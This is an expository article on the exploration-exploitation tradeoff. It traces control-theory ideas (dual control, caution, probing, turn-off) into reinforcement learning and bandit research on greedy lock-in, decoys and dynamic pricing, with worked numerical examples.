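# Caution, probing and turn-off in reinforcement learning agents: how far the tradeoff from control theory carries over

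## The tradeoff in control theory and its translation into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner, called an agent, learns by acting. The agent takes actions in an environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect. After each action, the environment moves into a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. For example, an agent might set a heater every minute and receive more reward the closer the room is to 20 degrees.

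The agent usually starts without knowing how its environment works. It may keep a model, a description of how the environment responds to each action. It may also keep a belief, a probability distribution over all the models that could be true. Each observation shifts the belief toward the models that predicted it better. The agent loses reward through its ignorance, and this loss is usually measured as regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. If the best action yields 0.75 a round on average and the agent keeps taking one that yields 0.5, its regret grows by 0.25 a round and reaches 25 after a hundred rounds.

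An agent's actions determine which data it gets, whereas a statistician may work with a fixed set of data. An action that looks good now may reveal nothing, and an informative action may use a lot of resources or do damage. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots and paper-mill regulators, studied this problem in the 1960s and 1970s and named the ways controllers can fail to handle it.

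### Dual control

In a pair of papers in 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum set out the problem of controlling a partly unknown system when each action both steers the system and affects what the controller learns about it. He called this dual control. Feldbaum treated the unknown properties of the system as part of its state. The controller then tracks the system's current condition and what the evidence so far implies about how the system works, and plans over both together. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, calls the probability distribution over this enlarged state the "hyperstate". In principle, dynamic programming gives the best action by solving the last decision first and working backwards.

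Controllers that solve such problems well differ from controllers that know their system in two ways, which Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, called caution and probing. Caution means weakening or avoiding an action because its effect is uncertain. Probing means choosing an action partly or wholly for the information it will yield. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, wrote the two as separate terms in the controller's expected cost. The caution term covers uncertainty that the next action can't remove but whose effect on the cost it can magnify. The probing term covers the uncertainty present at later decisions, which a well-chosen action now can reduce. In one case they plotted, the caution term rose steadily with the size of the first input and the probing term fell steadily, so the controller had to choose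 an intermediate input.

Sometimes a controller is so cautious that it stops producing the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Engineers call this turn-off, a term in use by the time of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

### Turn-off in one equation

The smallest system that shows all this has a single equation. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as

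x′ = ax + bu + noise

Here x is the present error, the distance from a target of zero, and x′ is the error one step later. The controller chooses the input u. It knows a, which governs how much of the error carries over by itself, but it doesn't know b, the strength and direction of the input's effect. This is like having a shower that is too cold and an unmarked tap, without knowing which way is hot or how far to turn. The cost of a step is the resulting squared error plus U times the squared input. The noise has variance Q.

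With b known, the best single input is u = −abx/(U + b²). With b unknown, the controller has a belief about it, here a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The simplest thing to do is to put μ where b should be:

u = −aμx/(U + μ²)

This is certainty equivalence, acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. The alternative is to average the cost over the whole belief before minimising it. That average comes to

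(ax + μu)² + σ²u² + Uu² + Q

and the term σ²u² is where caution comes from. An input that passes through an unknown gain comes out partly as extra randomness, and the larger the input, the more randomness it adds. Minimising the average gives the cautious law:

u = −aμx/(U + σ² + μ²)

The only change is the σ² in the denominator, so the less the controller knows about b, the less it does. But what it does also determines what it learns. After the controller has seen x′, the variance of its belief about b becomes

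σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q)

The inverse of the variance measures how precisely b has been estimated, and each step adds u²/Q to it. A larger input therefore gives more information about b, and an input of zero gives none, because b then has no influence on what happens next.

The two laws can choose very different inputs. Suppose a = 1, U = 0, μ = 0.5, σ² = 4, x = 1 and Q = 1. The standard deviation of the belief is 2, four times its mean, so under this belief there is about a 40 percent chance that the input pushes the wrong way. Certainty equivalence ignores this and applies u = −2, which would cancel the error exactly if b were 0.5. The expected squared error after that step is 17, compared with 2 for doing nothing, but the step reduces the variance from 4 to 0.24. The cautious law applies u = −0.12. Its expected squared error is 1.94, slightly better than doing nothing, and it leaves the variance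 at 3.79. Because such a small input reveals little about b, the controller faces nearly the same uncertainty at the next step and has nearly the same reason to hold back.

### Why probing needs a second step

The cautious law is correct when only one step remains. No later decision could use information about b, so that information has no value and the cautious input is the best one. For the same reason, as Klenske and Hennig point out, it is also the best last step of any longer problem. The mistake is using the one-step answer at every step, as if each were the last.

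With two steps to go, the first input also changes the belief the controller will use to choose the second input. A more precise belief lowers the expected loss from that choice. The table extends the same numerical example to two steps. The cautious law chooses the second input in every case because it is optimal for the last step.

| First input | Expected squared error after one step | Variance of the belief about b | Expected total cost of both steps |
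|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (certainty equivalence) | 17.0 | 0.24 | 19.0 |
| 0 (no action) | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.9 |
| −0.12 (cautious) | 1.9 | 3.79 | 4.8 |
| −0.3 (best for two steps) | 2.1 | 2.94 | 4.6 |

The best first input is about two and a half times the cautious one. It makes the first step slightly worse than doing nothing would, but the improvement at the second step more than makes up for the loss. This is a minimal example of probing, and the gain is only a few percent. Over a longer horizon, the information can improve more decisions.

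Even this toy problem quickly becomes hard to solve. Klenske and Hennig show that the expected cost of two steps already has no closed formula, and they estimate it by drawing random samples. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, lecture slides that share their title with the 1987 report, carries the same system (with a = 1 and U = 0) to 30 steps, which is feasible because its hyperstate reduces to two numbers that fit on a grid. Most systems don't reduce this far. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, says the optimal solution is straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding to find, and *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes exact dual control as tractable only for relatively small problems.

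### What restarts a controller that has turned off

Klenske and Hennig write that a cautious controller under turn-off "will never learn or act", even when the error is large. That is true in the limit where the variance goes to infinity while the error stays fixed. At any finite variance, the cautious input is proportional to the error x. With the numbers above, it equals −0.118 times the error, so an error of 17 would produce an input of −2, the same large, informative input that certainty equivalence applied at an error of 1. Since a = 1, the error does not decay when the controller applies almost no input. Noise therefore accumulates and moves the error away from zero, which makes the inputs larger, and learning speeds up again.

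This also fits Åström's 1987 findings on the optimal law. When errors are large, the optimal law is close to the cautious law, presumably because the cautious law's inputs are already informative. When the estimates are poor and the error is only moderate, which is where turn-off does its harm, the optimal law acts more strongly than either the cautious law or certainty equivalence.

How much the restart helps depends on the system. If the magnitude of a is well below 1, errors die away by themselves and may never get large enough to force much learning, though the lack of learning also does less harm. The problem is worse if b drifts over time. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, course slides from the Technical University of Denmark, describes a loop in which high uncertainty about b dampens the input, the damped input yields less information, and the uncertainty grows further.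 Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not time-varying systems in general. Sternby (1978), in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, had similarly concluded that the cautious regulator seems to work well in many cases, but that the possibility of turn-off is a serious drawback. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, studied the problem in a more applied setting, comparing a cautious and a dual controller on a simplified model of helicopter vibration.

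The restart fails altogether if the belief about b has mean exactly zero. The cautious law then gives zero input whatever the error, which produces no data about b, so the mean stays at zero and so does the next input. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated such a case over two periods, in a system with a constant push away from the target. Four controllers, two of them designed to take account of learning, applied no input in the first period and had an expected cost of 24.10. Using 10,000 simulated runs per candidate, they found that the best first input was 1.67, which reduced the expected cost to 17.60. The purpose of this input was to learn the sign of b, and the initial belief about b gave no reason to prefer 1.67 to −1.67.

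Two things limit what this result shows. First, a mean of exactly zero is a narrow special case. In the other six cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse ran, caution dominated probing, and the plain cautious law came close to the optimum in most of them. They attribute this partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, the information a controller picks up from inputs it applied for other reasons. Second, certainty equivalence was among the four controllers that did nothing, so caution can't explain the inaction. The controllers did nothing because of the estimate itself, and acting on that estimate produced no data that could contradict it.

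### From control to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for most of this. Exploitation is acting on what the agent already knows, and exploration is acting to learn more. The correspondence is close enough that *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) equates Feldbaum's duality with the exploration-exploitation tradeoff.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
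|---|---|
| Controller and control law | Agent and policy |
| System, or plant | Environment |
| Cost to keep low | Reward to keep high |
| Control | Exploitation |
| Probing | Exploration |
| Optimal dual control | Bayes-adaptive planning |

Bayes-adaptive planning treats the agent's belief as part of the state, so the agent takes into account how each action will change what it knows and what it will do as a result. This is the same construction as Feldbaum's and is just as hard to compute. Klenske and Hennig treat the two as one idea.

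The other terms correspond less closely. The closest counterpart of certainty equivalence is the greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best on current estimates and never explores on purpose. Caution has no single counterpart. Pessimistic agents and risk-averse agents both hold back, but for different reasons, and not always because they lack knowledge. Much of the exploration in reinforcement learning is also cruder than probing in the strict sense. Some agents occasionally act at random, as an engineer does by adding a perturbation signal to the input. Others add an exploration bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions. Ritschel lists both methods among the practical remedies for turn-off, along with a minimum input size and an upper limit on the uncertainty.

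In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, an early paper explicitly connecting control theory and reinforcement learning, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) derived exploration bonuses from a form of dual control, using a certainty-equivalence approximation. Their method combines a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty with a rule for turning that uncertainty into exploratory behaviour. They tested it on mazes with moveable barriers, where the agent's beliefs about which way is blocked can go out of date, and compared it with DYNA, an earlier learning system that used exploration bonuses.

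A bonus for uncertainty is only a proxy for the value of information, and the two can differ. Klenske and Hennig show this with a simulated cart on a rail whose slope has an unknown shape. The cart must first hold its position precisely, then its position doesn't matter for several steps, and then it must make a series of accurate moves. The certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident and still had a bad model when the moves began. The controller with a bonus explored throughout, even when the cart's position mattered. An approximate dual controller waited to explore until the position didn't matter. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 1.96 for the dual controller, 2.49 for certainty equivalence and 2.64 for the bonus, so the bonus did worse than no deliberate exploration. A controller that knew the true parameters averaged 1.75.

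In another experiment, the controllers modelled the parameters as drifting. The bonus controller kept retesting a parameter that no longer mattered, and its average cost was 84.91, against 1.62 for the dual controller. These systems are very simple and were chosen to bring out such differences, so the size of the gap shouldn't be taken as typical. The gap arises because a bonus rewards any reduction in uncertainty, while dual control values only reductions that will improve a later decision, and this difference applies beyond these systems.

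Dual control also doesn't need a separate reward for curiosity. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that tries to bring a system to its best operating point without knowing where that point is. The expected squared distance from that point is the sum of the squared distance from the controller's best guess and the remaining uncertainty of that guess. The controller reduces the first term through exploitation and the second through exploration.

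### A safe option and an uncertain one

The scalar system is awkward for comparing very different kinds of agents, so this section uses a simpler problem. In each round, the agent chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The safe option gives 1 with probability 1/2, and the agent knows this. The uncertain option gives 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and the agent believes with probability 0.2 that it is good. Whether the uncertain option is good never changes, and the agent can learn about it only by taking it.

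Under the agent's current beliefs, the uncertain option has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3/4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.35 a round, compared with 0.5 for the safe option. A greedy agent therefore takes the safe option, learns nothing about the other one, and makes the same choice in the next round. This is the right choice four times out of five, but when the uncertain option is actually better, the agent misses out on an average of 0.25 a round for as long as the choice is repeated.

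Trying the uncertain option lowers expected reward by 0.15. The option looks better only if the agent's belief that it is good exceeds 1/2. One success raises that belief from 0.2 to only 3/7 (about 0.43), but two in a row raise it to 9/13 (about 0.69). An agent that looks only one try ahead therefore finds no value in trying the option, since neither result would change its choice.

The greedy agent's behaviour looks a lot like turn-off, but it has a different cause. In the scalar system uncertainty itself made acting costlier, through the term σ²u². Here the expected reward of the uncertain option is 0.35 whether the agent is unsure about it or knows for a fact that it pays 0.35. An agent that cares only about expected reward has no caution in this choice at all. What holds it back is a low estimate. A good many things get called excessive caution in learning agents, and four questions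 help to tell them apart:

1. Does the agent's own choice cut off the data that would correct it?
2. Is uncertainty the cause? One way to check is to swap the unknown quantity for a known one with the same average. If the agent behaves the same, its uncertainty wasn't what stopped it.
3. Does the loss persist? A short stall differs from a permanent one, and stopping may be no failure at all, since even an ideal Bayesian agent stops exploring once further information isn't worth its price.
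4. Can anything restart learning?

Turn-off in the full sense means answering yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. The cautious controller clearly passes the swap check, because it would have applied −2 if it had known that b was 0.5, but under uncertainty it applied only −0.12. When b is constant, however, its stall tends to end because the growing error forces it to act. Bar-Shalom and Tse's idle controllers had no way to escape inaction, but they fail the swap check because a controller that knew b was zero would also have stayed idle. They show lock-in, which means settling on an inferior action because the data it produces never contradict the mistaken model behind it.

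The greedy agent in the safe-or-uncertain choice is in the same position, but it has no growing error to get it out. The safe option keeps giving a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, as the agent expects, however good the other option is.

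## Greedy policies that lock in a mistaken model

A greedy agent estimates each action's reward from its data, takes the action with the highest estimate, adds the result to its data and repeats. Unlike a cautious controller, which overreacts to its uncertainty, a greedy agent ignores its own and keeps collecting data. It can still get stuck with a mistaken model if the data from its chosen action fit that model as well as the true one.

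In the safe-or-uncertain choice, this happens immediately, and the agent never tries the uncertain option. Under the agent's own belief, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 a round, or 50 over a thousand rounds. That average combines a one-in-five chance of losing 250 with a four-in-five chance of losing nothing.

An agent can make this mistake even without a low starting belief. Suppose it thinks the uncertain option is equally likely to be good or bad, and gets one free try. Even a good option gives a reward of 0 one time in four. If that happens on the free try, the agent lowers its belief that the option is good to 1/4 and its estimate of the expected reward to 0.375, then switches permanently to the safe option.

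Textbooks have long used examples like this to argue that agents must explore. But some greedy learners do well, and for a long time it was unclear when greedy learning works and when it fails. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the conditions for a large class of problems.

### Decoys

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. In the basic version that Slivkins and colleagues study, each option has a fixed mean reward between 0 and 1, and each reward is that mean plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The agent has a finite list of candidate models, each of which assigns a mean to every option. The true model is on the list, an assumption known as realizability. The agent starts with some warm-up data. In each round after that, it picks the model with the smallest sum of squared errors over all its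 data and takes the option with the highest mean under that model.

A decoy is a wrong model that ranks an inferior option first and is right about what that option pays. Write f\*(a) for the true mean of option a, and a\* for the truly best option. A model f′ whose best option is a′ is a decoy if

f′(a′) = f\*(a′) < f\*(a\*)

An agent that adopts the decoy takes a′ and on average gets the reward it expects, so more data about a′ only confirm its estimate.

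The opposite condition is self-identifiability. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior option, the list of models and that option's exact mean would be enough to prove it inferior. This holds exactly when the true model has no decoy on the list.

The safe-or-uncertain choice has a decoy only if the uncertain option is good. The decoy is the model in which that option is bad. Both models give the safe option a success probability of 1/2, so a greedy agent that believes the decoy can keep choosing the safe option forever without discovering its mistake. If the uncertain option is bad, an agent that wrongly chose it, expecting a success rate of 3/4, would succeed only a quarter of the time and soon switch to the safe option.

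### A decoy in numbers

Suppose options A and B have true means of 0.5 and 0.7. The agent considers two models, the true one and a rival in which A's mean is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. The rival is a decoy because it ranks A first and gives the correct mean for A.

The agent starts with one warm-up sample of each option. The sample of A adds the same squared error to both models, so only the sample of B affects which model fits better. The agent adopts the rival if that sample is below 0.5, and therefore closer to 0.3 than to 0.7. The sample is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and variance 1, so this happens with probability Φ(−0.2), about 42 percent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Once it adopts the rival, the agent takes A. Every further sample of A also adds the same error to both models, so the difference between their errors never changes and the agent takes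 A forever.

The remaining 58 percent of agents start with B and stay with it only while the average of their B samples is above 0.5. If noise pulls that average below 0.5 even once, they abandon the true model and switch to A. They never switch back, because nothing they see on A can drive them away from the decoy. The total probability of ending up on A is about 75 percent, by a standard formula for random walks.

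If only the rival model changes, to A = 0.7 and B = 0.5, the agent recovers without exploring on purpose. An unlucky start can still lead it to take A, but it then expects 0.7 on average and gets 0.5. The two means add up to 1.2 in both models, so the agent knows their sum and can infer from A's results that B is better. Playing B would also expose the error.

### What the theorem establishes

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for every finite list of models, the existence of a decoy determines whether the greedy agent's regret per round becomes negligible. Let K be the number of options and Γ the smallest nonzero difference, on any option, between the true model and another model on the list. If there is no decoy, the agent's expected regret after t rounds is at most the number of warm-up rounds plus a constant times (K/Γ)² log t, so its average per round approaches zero as t grows.

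The proof shows that the agent can't take an inferior option very often. After roughly K/Γ² tries, ignoring logarithmic factors, the option's average reward is very probably within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any model on the list with the wrong mean for this option is off by at least Γ, so the average identifies the correct value. The true model's total squared error, computed from the options' average rewards, stays small throughout, while a model with the wrong mean for this option accumulates a larger error. The agent's best-fitting model must therefore have the right mean for the option. Without decoys, any such model also ranks the option below another, so the agent stops taking it.

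If there is a decoy, suppose the agent starts with one sample of every option. The theorem then gives a positive probability p that the agent takes the decoy's option in every later round. Here the proof combines two events:

- The warm-up samples of all the other options happen to land close to the decoy's predictions.
- The running average of the decoy's own option stays close to its true mean forever.

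If "close" means within half the decoy's smallest difference from any other model, these events make the decoy the best-fitting model in every round. The agent never samples the other options again, so it never gets the data that would correct the unlucky warm-up. The events are independent because they concern different options, and each has positive probability, so the probability p that they all occur is also positive. Expected regret therefore grows each round by at least p times the gap between the best option and the decoy's option.

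"Failure" here means linear regret, which even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent lock-in produces, because it adds a fixed amount to the expected loss of every round. Linear regret on some warm-up data is enough to count as failure, because success has to hold for any warm-up data. The guaranteed lower bound on p proves that lock-in can happen but is useless as an estimate of how often it does. The bound is e raised to minus a constant times K/Γ², with Γ now measured from the decoy. In the example with A and B, K/Γ² is 2/0.4² = 12.5. If the unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be about four in a million, although the true probability of lock-in is about 75 percent.

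How common are decoys? In several standard families of bandit problems, Slivkins and colleagues find them in almost every instance. The easiest to picture has a numerical action, such as a dose or a price, and a reward curve shaped like a hill:

reward = 0.8 − (action − 0.5)²

Suppose an agent believes the hill is 0.1 further left and 0.01 lower than it really is. The peak of this mistaken hill, at 0.4 with height 0.79, lies exactly on the true curve. The agent therefore chooses 0.4, receives 0.79 on average as predicted, and has no reason to look further right. It loses only 0.01 a round. If it instead believed in a hill with its peak at 0.2 and height 0.71, which also touches the true curve at its own peak, it would lose 0.09 a round.

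These results carry over approximately to infinite lists of models. The agent succeeds if knowing an inferior option's mean even approximately is enough to show that the option is inferior. It fails if there is a decoy that isn't right at the edge of the set of allowed models. The theorem doesn't cover cases that fall between these conditions, though this gap can be made as narrow as one likes.

### Situations and sequences of actions

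In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age or a customer's history. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each context. A decoy must rank an inferior policy first and predict that policy's reward correctly in every context. This condition is harder to meet than in a bandit without contexts, and varied contexts can make it impossible.

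Varied experience doesn't always correct a greedy agent's mistaken model. Suppose the reward of one option depends on a feature that no other option has. The true model gives this feature a large positive weight, while the mistaken model gives it a large negative one but is otherwise identical. An agent that acts greedily on the mistaken model avoids the option in every context, so none of its experience, however varied, bears on that weight.

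The same argument covers episodic reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts for a limited number of steps and then starts again. Each choice is now a policy for a whole episode. The agent observes the states it passes through as well as its reward, and it adopts the model under which its entire history was most likely. A decoy must therefore match the true environment in the full probability distribution of observations and rewards under the decoy's best policy, not just in the average reward, so richer observations leave fewer decoys. Some can still remain, because a model can be right about everything along the agent's usual route and wrong about a corridor the agent never enters.

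Slivkins and colleagues prove the same division into success and failure here. They assume that there are finitely many models, policies and outcomes, and that any outcome possible under one model is possible under all of them, so no single observation can rule out a model. Although the agent starts with a batch of trial episodes for every policy, it still has a positive probability of locking in permanently when there is a decoy.

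### The price that reveals nothing

Researchers found that certainty equivalence can lock in a mistaken model long before there was a general theory of greedy learning. In 1976, T. W. Anderson and John Taylor simulated a regulator that steers a system's output toward a fixed target. The output was a straight-line function of the input, with unknown slope and intercept. The regulator fitted a line to its data by least squares and applied the input that would hit the target if the line were correct. Anderson and Taylor conjectured that its estimates would converge to the truth. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved this by showing that with positive probability the inputs settle at the edge of the permitted range. When the regulator keeps repeating one input, it estimates the output at that input more accurately but learns nothing about the slope.

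Sellers who don't know how customers respond to prices face the same problem. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a simple case in which a seller offers a product to one customer at a time, at any price p between 0.5 and 1.5, and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller has no costs and knows that one of two descriptions of how customers respond to prices is right, but not which one.

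| | Price-sensitive customers | Less sensitive customers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a sale at price p | 1.4 − 0.9p | 0.8 − 0.3p |
| Best price | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Expected revenue per customer at the best price | 0.544 | 0.533 |
| Expected revenue per customer at a price of 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a price of 1, a sale has probability 1/2 under both descriptions. This price is uninformative, because neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief.

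The seller keeps a belief q that the customers are the less sensitive kind, updates it by Bayes' rule and charges the price that maximises expected revenue under that belief. This is greedy in a slightly different sense from the agent above, which picks the best-fitting model. The seller's price rises from 0.78 at q = 0 to 1.33 at q = 1, passing through 1 at q = 2/3. A seller who reaches a belief of exactly 2/3 charges 1, learns nothing and so keeps charging 1.

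The belief tends toward 2/3, though hitting that value exactly seems unlikely. At q = 0.5 the seller charges about 0.92, the two sale probabilities are 0.575 and 0.525, and a refusal raises the belief to 0.53. At q = 0.64 the price is 0.98, the probabilities are nearly equal, and a refusal raises the belief only to 0.644. The closer the belief gets to 2/3, the less the seller learns from each customer. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight-line demand the belief can never cross 2/3.

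A seller who starts at 50-50 gets stuck at a belief of 2/3 three times out of four, and then loses 6 to 8 percent of the best achievable revenue on every customer. If the customers are in fact less sensitive, the belief should climb to 1, but it would have to pass 2/3 on the way, so it always ends at 2/3 and the price always ends at 1. If the customers are price-sensitive, the belief ends at either 0 or 2/3, each with probability one half, because a Bayesian's average final belief across both cases must equal the starting belief. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average loss after 500 customers equaled the full revenue from about 27 of them and was still growing at a steady rate.

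This seller never becomes convinced of a false description but can lock in as firmly as one who does. At q = 2/3, the average of the two demand lines is 1 − 0.5p, and the best price for that line is 1. The averaged line is correct at that price and wrong at every other price, so it has the same effect as a decoy even though it isn't one of the two candidates.

Small changes to the greedy policy can prevent lock-in with little lost revenue. When Harrison and colleagues forbade all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the total loss levelled off at the revenue from about seven customers. In another version, the seller charged 0.5 whenever the belief came within 0.3 of 2/3 and otherwise stayed greedy, and the loss after 2,000 customers equalled the revenue from about four. Charging 1 instead of 0.5 in these experiments raised the loss to the revenue from more than a hundred customers,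 since an experiment helps only if the competing models predict different results.

These remedies require the seller to know where the uninformative point is. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) removes this requirement. It shows that a certainty-equivalent seller may never find the best price, and adds the rule that each new price must lie outside a small interval around the average of all past prices. The interval shrinks as data accumulate, so prices vary enough to reveal the slope of demand but can still converge to the best price. With this rule, regret over T periods grows only slightly faster than the square root of T for a broad class of demand curves.

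*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) examines whether a seller or regulator can escape lock-in without any such rule when the unknown parameter changes over time. It shows that fluctuations in the parameter don't rule out lock-in, but that the agent does escape if the parameter drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. The paper also shows that estimates can converge to an uninformative point in the interior even when the permitted range has no edges, which corrects an impression left by the work of Lai and Robbins that the problem lies at the edges.

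### How often greedy learners fail

Most of these results establish only that the probability of failure isn't zero. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) estimates this probability for the simplest bandit, which has two unrelated options that pay 1 or 0. The model is motivated by online reviews. Each customer reads all earlier results, makes one choice and adds the result, with no reason to experiment for the benefit of strangers. If every customer picks the option with the better average, together they behave exactly like a single greedy agent.

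Suppose the crowd starts with N results for each option. Banihashem and colleagues show that when the two options' means differ by less than about 1/√N, the probability that nobody ever again chooses the better option is at least a constant times 1/√N. With N = 100, that is roughly one in ten for a gap below about 0.1, although the unspecified constants could change these figures considerably. Such a lock-in is far more likely than the better option scoring 0 in all N initial results. The probability of that falls exponentially with N, and is 0.4 to the hundredth power if the better option succeeds 60 percent of the time and N is 100. For larger gaps, the lower bound on the probability of lock-in falls quickly, because the initial results usually show which option is better.

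A greedy agent can lock in the worse option through ordinary bad luck alone. The better option's initial average has to come out low by about 1/√N, and the worse option's average must then never dip below a line slightly under its true mean. The probability that an average stays above such a line forever is roughly proportional to the line's distance below the mean. That distance is also about 1/√N, so the overall probability of lock-in is of the same order.

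Not all real customers go by plain averages, and the result also covers those who don't. After n observations of an option, a customer may score it anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where η sets how far judgments can stray. An optimist uses the top of this range and a pessimist the bottom. Given enough initial data and a small gap, the probability of failure is still at least of the order of e^(−cη), for some constant c > 0, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with N. Mild optimism makes lock-in rarer but doesn't remove it, and regret stays linear for any fixed η. This explains why UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, uses a level of optimism that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

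Pessimism gives no such protection. However pessimistic customers are, and even if some are more pessimistic than others, the guaranteed failure rate is about the same as when they rely on plain averages. Pessimists apply the largest markdown to the option with the fewest results, which is the one that needs more testing. However, if a fraction of the customers is optimistic enough, their choices supply data on the better option, and the others then choose it based on that evidence.

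These customers each choose only once, so exploring could never benefit them. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives each newcomer several consecutive rounds, as when a person prompts an AI system a few times and keeps the best answer. Each newcomer knows all earlier results and plans optimally for their own rounds. They may skip a round, and they incur a small penalty for each try. They may care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

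For any fixed number of rounds per person, learning still fails with positive probability if the cost of a try is small enough. Regret, averaged over the starting beliefs, grows linearly. An early run of failures can make the better option look so poor that even a run of successes within one person's rounds wouldn't put it ahead. No newcomer then tries it, so the evidence about it doesn't change.

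The safe-or-uncertain choice shows why a series of agents with only a few rounds each may never explore. A newcomer with two rounds gains nothing from trying the uncertain option, since one success would raise its expected reward only to 0.46, still below the safe option's. With three rounds, two successes in a row would lead the newcomer to prefer the uncertain option, but they have a probability of 0.16 and would improve the last round by less than 0.1. The first try alone lowers expected reward by 0.15. So the newcomer takes the safe option three times, and the next newcomer starts with the same belief and does the same.

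One exception occurs when newcomers can't skip rounds and care only about their single best result. After they have had a success, the remaining rounds make no difference to them. If they then choose at random, their choices produce the missing data and the crowd learns. The guaranteed minimum probability of failure also shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds per person grows. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the actual probability falls.

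## When learning needs no deliberate probing

A locked-in agent lacks data about an action it no longer takes. In some environments it gets those data whatever it does, and in others they are so easy to get that a little random variation is enough. In both kinds of environment, greedy and certainty-equivalent agents can do about as well as agents that explore.

### Systems without a dual effect

In control theory, the extreme case is a system with no dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, define this as a system in which the controller's remaining uncertainty is the same whatever inputs it applied earlier.

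A small change to the one-equation system from control theory produces this case. Suppose the controller knows a and b but not a constant push c:

x′ = ax + bu + c + noise

After each step the controller can subtract ax + bu from x′, which leaves c plus noise. Every step therefore measures c equally well, whatever the input. With a noise variance of 1 and an initial variance of 4, the variance of the belief about c falls to 0.8 after one step and to about 0.1 after ten. The controller also has no reason to be cautious. If the belief about c has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error is (ax + bu + μ)² + σ² + Q. Because σ² no longer multiplies the input, the controller should act as if c were μ.

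According to Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal in linear systems with quadratic costs, for every weighting of the costs, if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the "only if" half. In their counterexample, a sensor shows only the sign of the state, and only at every other step. The certainty-equivalent input happens to be zero, which is also the most informative input, so the controller gets as much information as it can without deliberate probing.

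The safe-or-uncertain choice loses its dual effect if the agent sees after every round the reward each option would have given. The greedy agent still begins with the safe option, but it switches whenever the uncertain option has at least two more successes than failures. If the uncertain option is good, the agent wrongly takes the safe one in five rounds on average over its lifetime, for a total loss of 1.25. Without the extra feedback, it loses 0.25 every round.

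### Varied cases

Few real decisions come with such feedback. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives this example, along with bail and clinical trials. Exploring in these settings means giving someone a decision that looks worse for them so that others may benefit later. But the differences between people can take the place of exploration.

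Suppose a doctor has two treatments and each patient has one measurement z, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Treatment 1 has an average effect of β₁z and treatment 2 of β₂z, with both slopes unknown. A greedy doctor who has the slopes in the wrong order gives every patient the wrong treatment. But whichever slope the doctor thinks is larger, half the patients get each treatment, so both estimates keep improving until the doctor notices the mistake.

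Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the general version of this condition covariate diversity. Let X be the vector of a case's features. For every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must be at least some constant λ₀ > 0. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the cases in which an agent with certain estimates would choose a given option. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much those cases vary in the direction in which they vary least. In the example with two treatments, λ₀ is 1/6.

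With two options, linear rewards and this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's regret grows only as log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve here. Whatever its current estimates, the agent chooses each option with at least some minimum probability, and the data on each option cover every direction. The estimation errors therefore shrink like 1/√t. By round t, the agent chooses wrongly only when the two options' expected rewards differ by about 1/√t or less. If cases don't cluster where the options are nearly equal, a fraction of about 1/√t of them are that close, and a wrong choice in such a case loses about 1/√t in reward. The expected loss in round t is then about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T over T rounds.

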